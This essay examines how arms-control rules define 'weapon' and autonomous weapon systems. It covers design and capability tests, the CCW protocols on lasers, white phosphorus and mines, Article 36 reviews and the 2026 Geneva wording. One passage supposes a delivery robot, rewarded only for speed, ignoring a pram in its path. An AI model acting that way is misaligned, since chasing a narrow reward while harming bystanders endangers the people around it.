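# Weapon-based bans and the harms of autonomous systems that are not weapons

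## How a rule decides what it covers

A weapon-based ban is a rule that forbids or restricts a class of objects because they are weapons. Most arms control treaties have this form, and some newer rules on artificial intelligence similarly classify systems by what their makers intend them for. Such rules leave out many machines that are not weapons but can still injure people or do damage. A small consumer drone, for example, can deliver a parcel or collide with an aircraft. If someone sees it over an airport, controllers may close the runway even though it has hit nothing. With a grenade attached, it can bomb a trench. The motors, the battery and most of the software are the same in all four cases, but almost everyone would count the grenade flight, and not the parcel delivery, as the use of a weapon.

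Whether a ban applies to the drone depends on how the ban defines its scope. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, calls a legal definition under-inclusive if it leaves out cases the rule should cover, and over-inclusive if it includes cases that don't need regulation, given the rule's purpose. Critics usually call weapon-based bans under-inclusive and the proposed fixes over-inclusive.

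Legal theorists have long disputed whether a rule's words alone determine what it covers. In 1958 the philosopher H.L.A. Hart imagined a rule against vehicles in a park. He argued that an ordinary car falls within the rule's "core", while roller skates or a toy car fall in a "penumbra" where a judge has to make a choice. The legal theorist Lon Fuller replied with the example of a working military truck that some local patriots want to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial. Fuller thought that nobody could tell whether the rule covered the truck without knowing the rule's purpose. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, points out that Fuller's example has force only because a truck is plainly a vehicle, and a memorial bed of poppies would have raised no such question.

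Fuller's method works best when it excludes something that a rule's words cover. Applying a weapons ban to a parcel drone would mean adding something the words leave out, which is much closer to the case of the bed of poppies. Treaty law does allow purpose some role. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters start from the ordinary meaning of the terms, in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. But states consent to a text, and it is hard to imagine a tribunal classifying a delivery drone as a weapon because it fell and hit someone.

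### Four tests

Definitions of dangerous things mostly rest on one of four tests, or on a mixture of them.

- A design test turns on what the maker built the thing to do. A law against flick knives that leaves bread knives alone is an example.
- A use test turns on what someone is doing, or means to do, with the thing. The bread knife becomes unlawful when its owner takes it to a fight.
- An effect test turns on the harm that the thing caused. Some councils list a dog as dangerous once it has bitten a person, whatever its breed.
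- A capability test turns on what the thing is able to do, whatever anyone made it for. A cycle path might be closed to any electric bicycle whose motor can push it past 25 kilometres an hour.

The tests give different results even for an ordinary word like "vehicle". Some people would apply a capability test and say that a truck welded to its plinth is no longer a vehicle, since it cannot move. But the phrase "disabled vehicle" makes sense, as Schauer notes, only because a vehicle that does not work is still a vehicle, and that reasoning is closer to a design test.

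Whether a weapons ban covers the drone depends on which test the ban uses. A design test excludes the drone when it carries the parcel, hits the aircraft or closes the runway. It may also exclude the grenade flight, unless fitting a release hook counts as making a new device. A use test covers the grenade flight, but covers the collision only if somebody intended it. An effect test covers the collision only after it happens, which is awkward for a rule that should work in advance. A capability test covers even the parcel flight, because a drone that can deliver a parcel can also hit an aircraft, close a runway or drop a grenade.

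### Autonomy, the law of war and the Geneva talks

An autonomous system is a machine or program that, once started, senses its surroundings and acts without a person directing each action. Examples include a robot vacuum cleaner and a drone that finds its own way to an address and steers around trees, but not a drone that a pilot steers by radio. Autonomy is a matter of degree. Many piloted drones fly home by themselves when they lose the radio link, and engineers use a standard scale with six levels of automation for cars. A non-weapon autonomous system is one that nobody has built or fitted to attack, such as a delivery drone or a driverless taxi.

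International humanitarian law (IHL), also known as the law of war, limits the effects of armed conflict for humanitarian reasons. It protects people who are not, or are no longer, taking part in the fighting, and it restricts the means and methods of warfare that the parties may use. IHL governs how the parties behave once a war has begun. As the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains, it does not determine whether a state was entitled to go to war, which is governed by the United Nations Charter.

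States have argued about autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), an IHL treaty. According to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, its purpose is to ban or restrict specific types of weapons that cause combatants unnecessary suffering or affect civilians indiscriminately. The convention contains only general provisions, and the specific rules are in five protocols, which deal with undetectable fragments, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. Any party may propose another protocol, and the parties can act before a weapon is used, as they did when they adopted the protocol on blinding lasers in 1995.

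Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has worked under the CCW on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), the treaty's name for weapon systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Progress is slow, partly because the CCW has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so one state can block a text. At the treaty's Review Conference in November 2026, opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers prevented a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Campaigners had counted 98 states that supported such a treaty or were open to negotiating one. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Russia resisted the word "negotiate" through the last night, and by half past three the draft said "elaborate"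 instead. The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to elaborate an instrument, whose legal form is still undecided. The same states could also block any definition wider than the present one.

The CCW is limited to weapons and, for the most part, to armed conflict. A delivery drone that falls onto a pedestrian in a city at peace is outside the treaty because it is not a weapon and because there is no armed conflict. Rewriting the definition to include the drone would not remove the limit to armed conflict.

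A good deal of confusion in Geneva comes from the word "function", which can mean what a thing is for or what it does. When a fire extinguisher holds a door open, its function is putting out fires in the first sense and holding the door in the second. Delegates often use the word in the second sense. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) refers to "identification, selection and engagement functions", and *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025), a report on the September 2025 session, describes delegations discussing the "critical functions" of LAWS. But proposals that mentioned a system's "primary function" meant what the system is for. In September 2026 the chair of the GGE put on record that the group had considered, and not adopted, wording based on a system's design purpose or its primary function, according to a speech-recognition transcript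 from the United Nations. Two delegations could therefore both ask for a definition based on function and want opposite things. "Purpose" is a clearer word for what a thing is for, and "capability" for what it can do.

### Three routes to harm

A system that is not a weapon can do harm in three different ways. In a collision, it hits a person, a vehicle or a building, and the damage comes from its mass and speed or from whatever it is carrying. In an obstruction, it gets in the way, as with the closed runway or a driverless taxi that stops in front of a fire engine. The harm from an obstruction comes through other people's reactions or through a delay, so it is harder to trace and measure. In repurposing, somebody adapts the system to attack, as with the grenade. A use test is well suited to repurposing because there is always a person who means to do harm, but collisions and obstructions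 can happen without such a person.

When a pilot flies a drone into an aircraft, a court can ask whether the pilot meant to do it, or was at least careless. When software chooses the path, there may be no intention to find, because no person chose that path. This is the main reason autonomy matters to the subject. Schuett describes one way this can happen, in systems that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. If the reward covers only the main goal, the system may in effect be indifferent to everything else, and it can badly disturb its surroundings while pursuing that goal. A delivery robot rewarded only for speed has, in this sense, no reason to go round a pram. Robohub's *What the past of robotics law says about its future* (2016) anticipated that courts would have to decide whether anyone is responsible for robot behaviour "no one intended or foresaw".

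Several of the best-known drone incidents had human pilots. They are good evidence of what a light drone can do to a larger aircraft or an airport's timetable, but they are no evidence that autonomous control makes such events more likely. It could make them rarer, if software keeps out of closed airspace more reliably than hobbyists do.

### The argument to be tested

The claim that weapon-based bans leave a gap is easier to assess as a chain of premises.

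1. A rule applies only to what its definition covers.
2. The leading definitions turn on being a weapon, or on a purpose to kill.
3. Autonomous systems outside those definitions can cause comparable harm.
4. No other rule deals with that harm adequately.
5. Lawmakers should therefore widen the definitions or replace them.

Premise 1, that a rule covers only what its definition covers, is the safest of these premises, though Fuller's truck example suggests making a small allowance for the rule's purpose.

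Premise 2, about what the leading definitions depend on, now needs qualifying. The GGE's report of September 2026 describes LAWS by what a system is "capable of", and the chair said that this wording governed the rest of the description. A purpose to kill therefore no longer decides whether a system is covered. But the description still requires "one or more weapons" among the system's parts, as Aurel Sari emphasises in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an analysis on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. An unarmed delivery drone remains outside the description, however capable it is. The part of premise 2 about being a weapon therefore still holds, at least in Geneva.

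Premise 3 is partly a question of fact, but it also depends on whether "comparable" refers to the size of the harms or to the kind of wrong involved. A driverless lorry can kill as many people as a small bomb. But the CCW's drafters chose weapons that cause needless suffering or harm soldiers and civilians indiscriminately, regardless of how many people they kill, and a road accident is not obviously the same kind of wrong. Someone who accepts that the harms are equal in size can still hold that they call for different rules.

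The sharpest disagreement is over premise 4, that no other rule deals adequately with the harm. Other law already covers much of it. Aviation authorities regulate where drones may fly, traffic and product liability law apply to cars, and anyone who hangs a grenade from a drone faces criminal law in peacetime and IHL in war. On this view, weapons treaties are meant to cover only some harms and other laws cover the rest, so it is a mistake to call the limits of the treaties a gap. The best reply is that existing law struggles with harm that is nobody's fault. Lemley and Casey (2019), who studied what courts can order after a robot does damage, observe that existing remedies run into trouble when the robot's owners have not acted wrongfully in any meaningful way. Ordering a robot to stop doing something is also difficult, since a court's normal threat, punishment for contempt, works on people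 and companies but not on robots. These are real difficulties, but they seem to support better liability rules at least as much as a wider ban. Strict liability, under which a maker or operator pays without having been at fault, exists for cases much like these, though it mostly applies after the injury.

Even if premises 1 to 4 were all true, the recommendation in 5 would not follow automatically, because wider definitions have drawbacks, mainly that they cover too much. Schuett finds that definitions by capability are almost inherently over-inclusive. An industrial robot and a vending machine can both physically manipulate their surroundings, but only the robot is likely to crush someone. Sari sees a milder version of the same problem in the new Geneva wording. Read literally, it could classify sensors and data systems that are not weapons as weapon components, merely because they can feed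 a targeting process. States might then have to put them through the legal review that the Geneva Conventions' Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons. A ban on everything able to hurt someone would cover the parcel drone, crop sprayers and ambulances.

In *You Might Be a Robot*, Casey and Lemley (2020) argue that even thoughtful definitions of robots risk being overbroad, underinclusive or soon irrelevant. Instead of seeking a perfect definition, they advise lawmakers to "regulate verbs, not nouns". A rule against flying near a runway, for instance, applies whether or not the flying object is a weapon. Schuett prefers to keep definitions but combine several elements in each, so that a rule might cover only systems with a certain capability in a certain application. This makes the rule less overbroad, but each added condition is another way for a dangerous system to fall outside it,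 which was the original objection to "weapon".

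## What the law means by "weapon"

The law of war has no general definition of "weapon". Treaties define particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers, and some governments have written wider definitions for their own use, mainly because Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires legal reviews. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether using it would break international law in some or all circumstances. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) notes that this is one of the few rules of the law of war that also apply in peacetime.

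Buchan reports wide agreement that a weapon is an instrument people can use to conduct "attacks", which IHL defines as acts of violence against the adversary. Taken literally, this definition covers almost any object, including chairs. But Buchan then describes weapons as instruments that do physical harm "in their normal or expected use". That description would exclude chairs and parcel drones, which can be used in attacks but normally are not.

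### Definitions for legal reviews

*A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, Coupland and Herby, 2006), written for the ICRC, relies on the ICRC's commentary on the treaty rather than defining "weapon" itself. According to the commentary, Article 36 covers "weapons in the widest sense" and the ways armed forces use them. Under the guide, reviews should therefore include "non-lethal" weapons, weapons bought off the shelf, and existing weapons that a state has modified. Officials who are unsure whether a device is a weapon should ask the reviewing authority, which then faces the same question.

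The guide's footnotes quote several national definitions from the period. Another widely cited definition is in a manual on air and missile warfare that a group of experts adopted in Bern in 2009. The manual, published by HPCR (2009), a research programme at Harvard University, is not legally binding.

| Definition | Key wording | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium, 2002 | "designed to put out of combat persons and/or materiel" | Design |
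| US Army, 1979 | "have an intended effect of injuring, destroying, or disabling" | Design, or use if the intention is the army's |
| Australia, 2005 | "used to destroy, injure, defeat or threaten" | Use |
| Norway, 2003 | "particularly suited for use in combat" | Capability |
| HPCR manual, 2009 | "used in combat operations" and "capable of causing" injury or damage | Use and capability |
| ICRC guide, 2006 | "weapons in the widest sense" | None stated |

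Suppose an army buys a commercial quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors, to drop grenades on trenches. The Australian wording covers it. The Norwegian wording probably does too, because a machine that can hover above a trench is well suited to combat. Read strictly, the Belgian wording covers the grenade and the release hook but not the quadcopter, whose designers intended it for photographers. Whether the American wording covers the quadcopter depends on whose intention counts, the manufacturer's or the army's. If the army buys the same quadcopter to carry blood to a field hospital, the Australian, Belgian and American definitions exclude it.

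None of these definitions uses an effect test, since a reviewer has to decide in advance.

The condition about combat operations makes the HPCR definition a good deal narrower than it looks. It looks like the widest of them because nearly every machine is "capable of causing" injury. *Methods and Means of Cyber Warfare* (2013), an article by a retired air commodore of the Royal Air Force, quotes the HPCR definition alongside another, in which a weapon is a device or substance that generates "an offensive capability" against an enemy person or object. The word "offensive" excludes the blood-carrying quadcopter without any reference to combat operations. Both definitions are based on capability, but each adds a condition to exclude ordinary machines.

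Lawand and colleagues make a similar distinction for the legal review. They write that a weapon's legality depends on how soldiers will use it on the battlefield as well as on "its design or intended purpose". But a state has to consider only the normal or expected use and need not foresee every misuse, because people can misuse almost any weapon.

Article 36 also covers "means" of warfare, so reviews extend to things that could not hurt anyone directly. Buchan adopts a definition under which equipment that is not a weapon counts as a means of warfare if it has a direct impact on a force's offensive capability. On this view, Lavender, software that the Israeli military used in Gaza to mark suspected militants as possible targets, needed a review, but software that only helps a military aircraft navigate does not. The test depends on an item's contribution to attacks, regardless of the danger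 it poses to bystanders. A targeting database would therefore need a review, while a driverless supply lorry, which can run people over, probably would not.

### Lasers designed to blind

The CCW's protocols have narrower definitions, which states negotiated word by word. Protocol IV, on blinding lasers, is the best documented case because Doswald-Beck, an ICRC lawyer, described the talks from experience in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996).

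The early drafts were about conduct. Sweden proposed to forbid the use of laser beams against people with "the intention or expected result" of seriously damaging their eyesight. The ICRC's draft began "Blinding as a method of warfare is prohibited". Of the 13 countries that spoke on these drafts, 12 approved of a ban on using lasers to blind, but many of them wanted to protect the lasers that armies already used to measure distances and mark targets, which can damage the eyes of anyone who looks into the beam. Britain and the United States worried that their soldiers would face war crimes charges for accidents. Britain added that it would have to restrict ordinary lasers, which would make other weapons less accurate. The German delegation replied that countries should worry about the potential victims of blinding rather than potential war criminals.

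The final text has a design test for the ban. Article 1 prohibits the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye, or to an eye with ordinary glasses or contact lenses. The delegations could not agree on what "specifically" meant. To the Americans it covered a laser that had blinding as just one of its purposes, whereas the French took it to mean "exclusively", and the British would have preferred "primarily". On the French reading, a manufacturer could have escaped the ban by giving the weapon a second use. The ICRC pressed the delegates to write out the American meaning, and the article now covers lasers with blinding "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions". ("Function" here means purpose.)

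Article 3 exempts blinding that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of the legitimate military use of lasers, including their use against optical equipment. Doswald-Beck argues that the exemption has limits. A laser that hits a camera may blind a bystander incidentally, but it is hard to call blinding incidental when a laser is aimed at binoculars, because it does nothing to the binoculars and blinds the person holding them.

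Two lasers of the time show how much a design test depends on what the maker writes down. In 1995 the Chinese company Norinco was marketing a portable laser at an arms fair, and its leaflet listed injuring an enemy's eyes as a major application. A rifle-mounted laser close to production in the United States could permanently blind people up to a kilometre away, but its manufacturer described its primary objective as detecting and jamming optical systems. Under Article 1, the Norinco leaflet would have been close to an admission that the laser was designed to blind. A government lawyer could have used the American description to argue that the rifle-mounted laser was lawful, at least until someone produced evidence that blinding was one of its purposes.

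In practice both weapons disappeared. The Pentagon stopped the American programme in October 1995, during the negotiations, and Norinco appears to have withdrawn its laser. Doswald-Beck took this as a sign that governments were following the protocol's general aim rather than the letter of its exemptions. That is encouraging, but political attention was strong at the time, and a definition also has to work after that attention has faded.

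Critics of weapon-based bans tend to overlook a second rule in Protocol IV. Article 2 requires states to take "all feasible precautions" against permanent blindness whenever they employ laser systems, and to train their forces accordingly. The drafters defined the lasers subject to this duty much more broadly than the ones they banned. It applies to range-finders and every other military laser, whatever their designers intended.

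### Why white phosphorus smoke shells escape Protocol III

Protocol III, adopted in 1980, restricts incendiary weapons, but its design test excludes shells that contain white phosphorus. The substance ignites on contact with oxygen, burns at around 815°C and can burn people badly. UNODA's *Incendiary Weapons* lists it with napalm as a substance found in incendiary weapons. White phosphorus also gives off thick white smoke, which armies use to hide their movements.

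1. The definition covers munitions, not chemicals. A bomb that its makers filled with white phosphorus to burn down a village would be an incendiary weapon. With any other phosphorus munition, one has to look at what its makers built it to do.
2. The munition must be "primarily designed" to set fire to objects or burn people. Armies order smoke shells to make smoke. The fire produces the smoke, so it is a necessary part of how the shell works, but it is not the main thing the designers were after. Ibbotson and Shang (2025) accordingly treat the smoke or light as the primary purpose and the burning as incidental.
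3. The protocol separately excludes munitions with incidental incendiary effects, and its list of examples includes smoke systems. Even a lawyer who won the argument about "primarily" would still have to deal with this exclusion.
4. The gunner's intention does not change the shell's design. According to Norwegian People's Aid's *Incendiary Weapons*, Human Rights Watch found that some governments, including that of the United States, think the protocol leaves white phosphorus munitions out even when soldiers fire them in order to burn.

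It is strange to call a fire "incidental" when it starts every time the shell works, and doing so seems open to the objection Doswald-Beck made about lasers and binoculars. But that objection is much harder to make here because Protocol III mentions smoke by name.

During the war in Gaza between December 2008 and January 2009, Israeli forces fired about 200 white phosphorus munitions from the ground into populated areas, according to Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2023). On 4 January 2009, three white phosphorus shells hit the Abu Halima family's home in northern Gaza. *Uncontrolled Burn*, a 2026 report by Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic, records that five family members died in the attack. Ghada Abu Halima, who was 21, had burns over her whole body and died nearly three months later, after surgery and skin grafts. Her two-year-old daughter, Farah, survived with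 scars on 80 per cent of her body. Phosphorus left in a wound can catch fire again when a doctor removes the bandage, and many doctors in Gaza had never treated such burns.

According to The Spokesman-Review's *Israel accused of war crimes*, the Israeli military replied at the time that its investigation was almost finished and that it had used its smoke shells "in accordance with international law". The military described the munitions by their purpose, as Protocol III does.

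Later uses of white phosphorus have led to the same dispute. Lebanon's health ministry counted at least 173 people injured by exposure to it by May 2024, according to The New Arab's *HRW finds Israel repeatedly used white phosphorus over homes in Lebanon*. On 3 March 2026 at least two white phosphorus shells burst above homes in the Lebanese town of Yohmor. Shells of this type scatter 116 burning felt wedges over an area 125 to 250 metres across. Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon* (2026) describes photographs of workers putting out fires in at least two homes and a car, though the researchers could not say whether anyone was hurt.

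A better definition alone would not have settled the Yohmor case. Israel is not a party to Protocol III, and the protocol restricts weapons fired from the ground less than those dropped from aircraft. Human Rights Watch counts this difference as a second loophole. Dozens of states and organisations have called for a review of the protocol, but Russia has blocked the consensus needed even to put it regularly on the agenda.

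If states wanted to cover white phosphorus, deleting "primarily" would not be enough, because the exclusion for smoke would remain. They could borrow the wording of Protocol IV, so that burning need only be one of the shell's purposes, but they would then argue about what the designers intended. A definition based on effects would cover the shells more reliably, but it would also cover tracer rounds, illuminating flares and many explosive shells, all of which start fires. For smoke, at least, a wider rule seems likely to hinder armies only modestly. Human Rights Watch points out that Israeli companies already make a smoke shell without white phosphorus, and that the Israeli army has used it.

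### Booby-traps and mines

Protocol II, also from 1980, goes further than the other two protocols in that it covers objects originally made for another purpose. It defines a booby-trap as any device or material "designed, constructed or adapted to kill or injure" that works unexpectedly when a person disturbs an apparently harmless object or does something apparently safe. If a soldier adapts a torch by hiding a charge in it that explodes when someone switches it on, the torch is a booby-trap, even if it was manufactured only to give light.

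With that wording, which includes "adapted", a rule would not require anyone to decide whether fitting a release hook to the drone to drop the grenade makes a new device. The booby-trap definition does not cover the flight over the trench, because the drone does not wait for a victim to touch it. It would cover a drone that someone had packed with explosives and left in a field for a curious passer-by, but not one that fell on the passer-by after a software fault, since nobody had adapted that drone to kill or injure anyone.

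A single adverb can change which mines a treaty covers. Protocol II, as amended in 1996, defines an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to explode through the presence, proximity or contact of a person. The 1997 Ottawa Convention, which bans such mines outright, uses nearly the same definition but omits "primarily".

The difference matters for a mine that is meant to stop vehicles but also has a tripwire for people on foot. Under the 1996 wording, its owner can say that its main purpose is stopping vehicles, so it is not an anti-personnel mine. Under the Ottawa wording, the mine is banned if its designers also meant a person to set it off, even if they cared more about vehicles.

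Many anti-vehicle mines have an anti-handling device, which explodes when someone tries to lift or disarm them. Several states declared that "primarily" was there to keep these mines out of the definition of anti-personnel mines. The Ottawa negotiators instead wrote an explicit exception for vehicle mines fitted with such devices. This was more careful, because the exception covers one known case, whereas "primarily" could exempt any mine with a second use.

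It kept the design test, though. The parties still disagree about vehicle mines with fuses so sensitive that a person walking past can accidentally set them off. Some argue that a mine that behaves like an anti-personnel mine is one. Others reply that the text defines a mine by its design, and these were designed for vehicles. A capability test would end that disagreement, since an engineer can measure how much pressure a fuse needs. The Convention on Cluster Munitions uses measurable thresholds of this kind.

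### What design tests are good for

Negotiators have kept choosing design tests over decades, and not only because some governments wanted loopholes. This suggests that the tests are not a drafting mistake, even if the white phosphorus case makes them look like one.

A design test can be applied before a weapon has hurt anyone. Doswald-Beck describes Protocol IV as the first ban since 1868 on a weapon that nobody had used on the battlefield. A rule on use would have allowed armies to buy the lasers and relied on everyone to show restraint in combat. A design test lets an official compare a device with its drawings, manuals and sales leaflets while it is still in a warehouse, though the American rifle laser shows how much the maker controls that evidence.

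Design tests also leave ordinary objects unrestricted. The delegates in Vienna would probably not have agreed to a protocol against blinding weapons without some assurance that they could keep their range-finders. Such an assurance matters even more for civilian machines such as crop sprayers.

Precedent is the weakest of the three reasons. "Primarily designed" appears in the 1980 incendiary weapons protocol, the chairman's draft on lasers and the 1996 mines protocol. Diplomats who need everyone's consent tend to reuse words that everyone has accepted before, which may help explain why some states argued for "designed to" in the 2026 talks on LAWS. But the precedents differ on whether harm must be the main purpose or just one purpose among several, which is the point that matters, and the Ottawa negotiators dropped "primarily" when they wanted a complete ban.

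All this supports using design to decide which objects to ban, but it gives much less support for leaving other objects without any rule. Protocol IV's duty of precaution covers all laser systems, which suggests that its drafters saw that an object might need a rule even if it wasn't banned.

### The rules on attacks

Defenders of the present law can fairly answer the complaint that its definitions are too narrow by pointing out that IHL's rules on attacks bind a party to a conflict whatever object it uses. Fighters must distinguish civilians from combatants, take feasible precautions, and not launch attacks that they expect to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the military advantage. A soldier who drives an unarmed lorry into a crowded market to kill the people there breaks these rules, although the lorry is not a weapon under anyone's definition. Similarly, according to the ICRC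 commentary quoted by Lawand and colleagues, the law prohibits using a precise weapon against civilians even though the weapon itself is lawful.

The case of white phosphorus largely supports this answer. Human Rights Watch calls the shelling of Yohmor unlawful without relying on Protocol III. It argues that bursting such shells in the air over homes is indiscriminate and violates the duty to take precautions. If that is right, the residents had legal protection despite the missing definition. But the gap made the violation harder to establish, because general rules require a judgement about each attack, based on facts that the attacker mostly controls. The Israeli military judged its own use of white phosphorus in 2009 to be lawful. A flat ban on air-bursting white phosphorus over towns would have left much less to argue about.

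The rules on attacks are also limited in scope. Like most of the CCW, they apply only in an armed conflict, and even then they cover only attacks, which are acts of violence against the adversary. If an army's supply drone loses power and falls through the roof of a house, that is an accident, not an attack. Additional Protocol I also requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, and a commander who kept flying drones known to fail might breach that duty. But the duty is general, and it is much harder to say what it requires of the person who wrote the drone's software.

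The rules on attacks don't restrict what anyone may make or own, either. *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law* contrasts these rules with bans on particular weapons, which prohibit production, transfer and stockpiling as well as use. The Ottawa Convention does prohibit all four, but not every weapons treaty does. Protocol IV bans only the use and transfer of blinding lasers. Ten states wanted to ban production too, but four objected that this would require verification, and the negotiators dropped the idea. Protocol III restricts only use. A state could therefore make and stockpile a weapon that clearly fits the definition in either protocol.

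Mines show why rules on possession can matter more than rules on use. The victim sets off the mine, sometimes years after the war, when the soldier who laid it may be dead. A rule on how to attack can do little about a device that keeps injuring people without anyone deciding to attack them. Rizkallah (2026), in *Lebanon's wartime decision to ban anti-personnel mines*, argues from the Lebanese army's experience of clearance that the effects of some weapons cannot be contained in time, space or intent. Lebanon took a formal step on 1 May 2026 towards becoming the Ottawa Convention's 162nd party.

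Article 36 is the part of IHL that should catch dangerous machines when states develop or buy them, but it is weaker in practice than on paper. Buchan cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct reviews, and many of the reviews are secret. The United States, which has not joined the treaty, reviews weapons as a matter of policy but not other means of warfare. Even a conscientious reviewer starts by deciding whether something is a weapon, a means or a method of warfare. An army that buys driverless lorries to carry food can decide that they are none of these, and Article 36 then requires no review, even if the lorries steer dangerously.

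## How the Geneva talks defined autonomous weapons

Like the officials who carry out legal reviews, the diplomats in Geneva had to define what they were dealing with. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, in 2013 the parties to the CCW first arranged an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons. They agreed on a provisional description thirteen years later, in September 2026.

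In 2019, the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons under these principles, and people remain responsible for decisions to use them, but the list doesn't describe the systems it covers. Principle (j) matters most for machines that are not weapons. Under it, measures that the parties take on autonomous weapons should not "hamper progress in or access to peaceful uses" of autonomous technology. India recited this principle in the final debate, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript. The parties had therefore agreed to leave civilian machines alone before they had agreed which machines counted as autonomous weapons.

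### The rolling text

In 2023 the parties gave the GGE the more definite task of formulating, by consensus, the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so the result could become a treaty, a political declaration or nothing at all. Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired 30 days of formal meetings over the next three years. From the second session of 2024 the group worked on a single draft, the "rolling text", which he revised as the talks went on. He described the process to the Review Conference's preparatory committee in September 2026, in a session that the United Nations also transcribed.

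The Congressional Research Service (2025) quotes the wording that the group provisionally accepted in November 2024 and notes that it is similar to the Pentagon's definition. The December 2025 wording comes from the *Rolling Text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025).

| Version | How the parts belong together | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | "integrated combination" | its components "enable the system to identify and/or select, and engage a target" |
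| December 2025 | "functionally integrated combination" | "can identify, select, and engage a target" |
| June 2026 | "functionally integrated technological components" | "can identify, select, and engage a target" |
| September 2026, adopted | "operating together" | "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" |

Removing "and/or" narrowed the description. Suppose a sailor identifies some approaching boats as hostile, and an automatic gun then selects and engages targets among them. The 2024 wording covers the gun, but the later versions don't, because the sailor did the identifying. Norway, which wanted a broad description, called the change a big concession.

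All four versions use "enable", "can" or "is capable of", so they define an autonomous weapon by what it is able to do, not what it was designed to do. The states that asked for "designed to" in 2026 therefore wanted to change a criterion that the draft had used for almost two years.

### "Designed to" against "capable of"

The group's last session opened on 31 August 2026 with about 30 hours of meeting time left. The transcripts of that week are machine-made and unofficial. The speech-recognition software sometimes turned "LAWS" into "loss", so quotations from the debate may be wrong by a word or two.

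Israel asked the group to replace "can" with "is designed to". According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate argued that weapons are defined by their design because design reflects the intended use, which a state needs to know when it defines or reviews a weapon. States had also already accepted such language in the CCW's protocols. China connected lethality with "the intention of design" and proposed a sentence under which LAWS are designed to kill people and capable of doing so. A system would have had to pass both tests, so the Chinese version would have covered fewer systems than either test alone.

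India preferred "designed to" but said that this was not a red line. Its delegate distinguished the phrase from "primarily designed to" in Protocol III, the wording that excludes white phosphorus smoke shells. The distinction is fair, because a machine with killing as its second purpose would fall outside "primarily designed to" but probably not "designed to". In den Bosch was still reluctant. He told the Chinese delegation that the phrase appeared in another protocol, but suggested that he was not fond of that protocol.

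Norway replied that design intent is "a very fickle thing to prove". Its delegate said that most weapons are designed to cause a kinetic effect, which soldiers can use for different purposes. A missile built to pierce armour also kills the crew, but its manufacturer can truthfully say it was designed to stop tanks. Norway therefore expected the Chinese wording to limit the definition of LAWS to systems meant for use against people. Switzerland warned that "designed to" would shift attention from what a system can do to its "stated design purpose". At the afternoon meeting, Ireland called the phrase another loophole, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript.

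Israel was right about the precedents, but a shell's abilities are more or less fixed when it leaves the factory, whereas a software update can give a drone the ability to choose targets years after it was designed. A reviewer applying a design test would then be reading documents about what is in effect a different machine. Capabilities can change too, but a reviewer can at least test the machine's current ones.

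The Geneva wording applies its capability test only to systems that contain a weapon. The usual objection to capability tests, that they cover too much, is therefore weaker here than it would be against a general law on dangerous machines. A crop sprayer can do a good deal of damage, but the test does not apply to it because it contains no weapon.

### How death came into the definition

The group's name had included the word "lethal" from the start, but there was no agreement on what it added. Russia wanted the description to include "causing death to a person". Its delegate argued that the group's mandate was about lethal systems, and that a description mentioning only "a target" would also cover attacks that damaged infrastructure and killed nobody. The United States proposed "with lethal force", which India insisted on and Israel supported.

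The two proposals are less alike than they sound, because a missile that strikes an empty bunker uses lethal force without causing a death.

Norway objected to the Russian wording on practical grounds. If a weapon counted as a LAWS only when somebody died, nobody could classify it until someone had fired it and seen the effects. Norway's delegate said that "lethal" describes, at most, a capacity. France and Austria added that IHL has no category of lethal weapons. Panama pointed out that IHL protects civilians from injury as well as death, and also protects civilian objects, so a text limited to killing would rewrite existing law.

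Subparagraph (b) of the draft already contained a compromise on this, under which using a system to injure a person or destroy an object did not by itself exclude it from the description. South Korea thought the group could add "with lethal force" or "causing death to a person" to the opening and leave (b) unchanged. New Zealand was more cautious. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that a reference to lethality in the opening would need an express understanding that it meant the weapon's capability and that a particular use need not kill anyone.

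By 3 September the chair had circulated a revised draft of the whole report, but he asked delegations not to discuss paragraph 25, which contains the description. "We are still doing some thinking on that," he told them, according to the meeting transcript (United Nations, 2026).

### The adopted wording

The opening of paragraph 25, as Sari quotes it on EJIL: Talk!, has four parts.

1. A LAWS is "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". At least one part has to be a weapon. The components might be cameras, processors or radio links. Chile had stressed during the debate that the description was not limited to systems with artificial intelligence.
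2. The combination "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target". It needs all three abilities. In military usage a target is a person or thing that someone intends to attack, and engaging it means using force against it.
3. It can do this "in a way that results in loss of life". These words were not in the August draft, and they go some way to meet Russia, the United States and the other states that wanted lethality in the opening.
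4. It does so "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Software that suggests targets to people, as Lavender did in Gaza, therefore seems to fall outside. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, drew the same conclusion about the rolling text.

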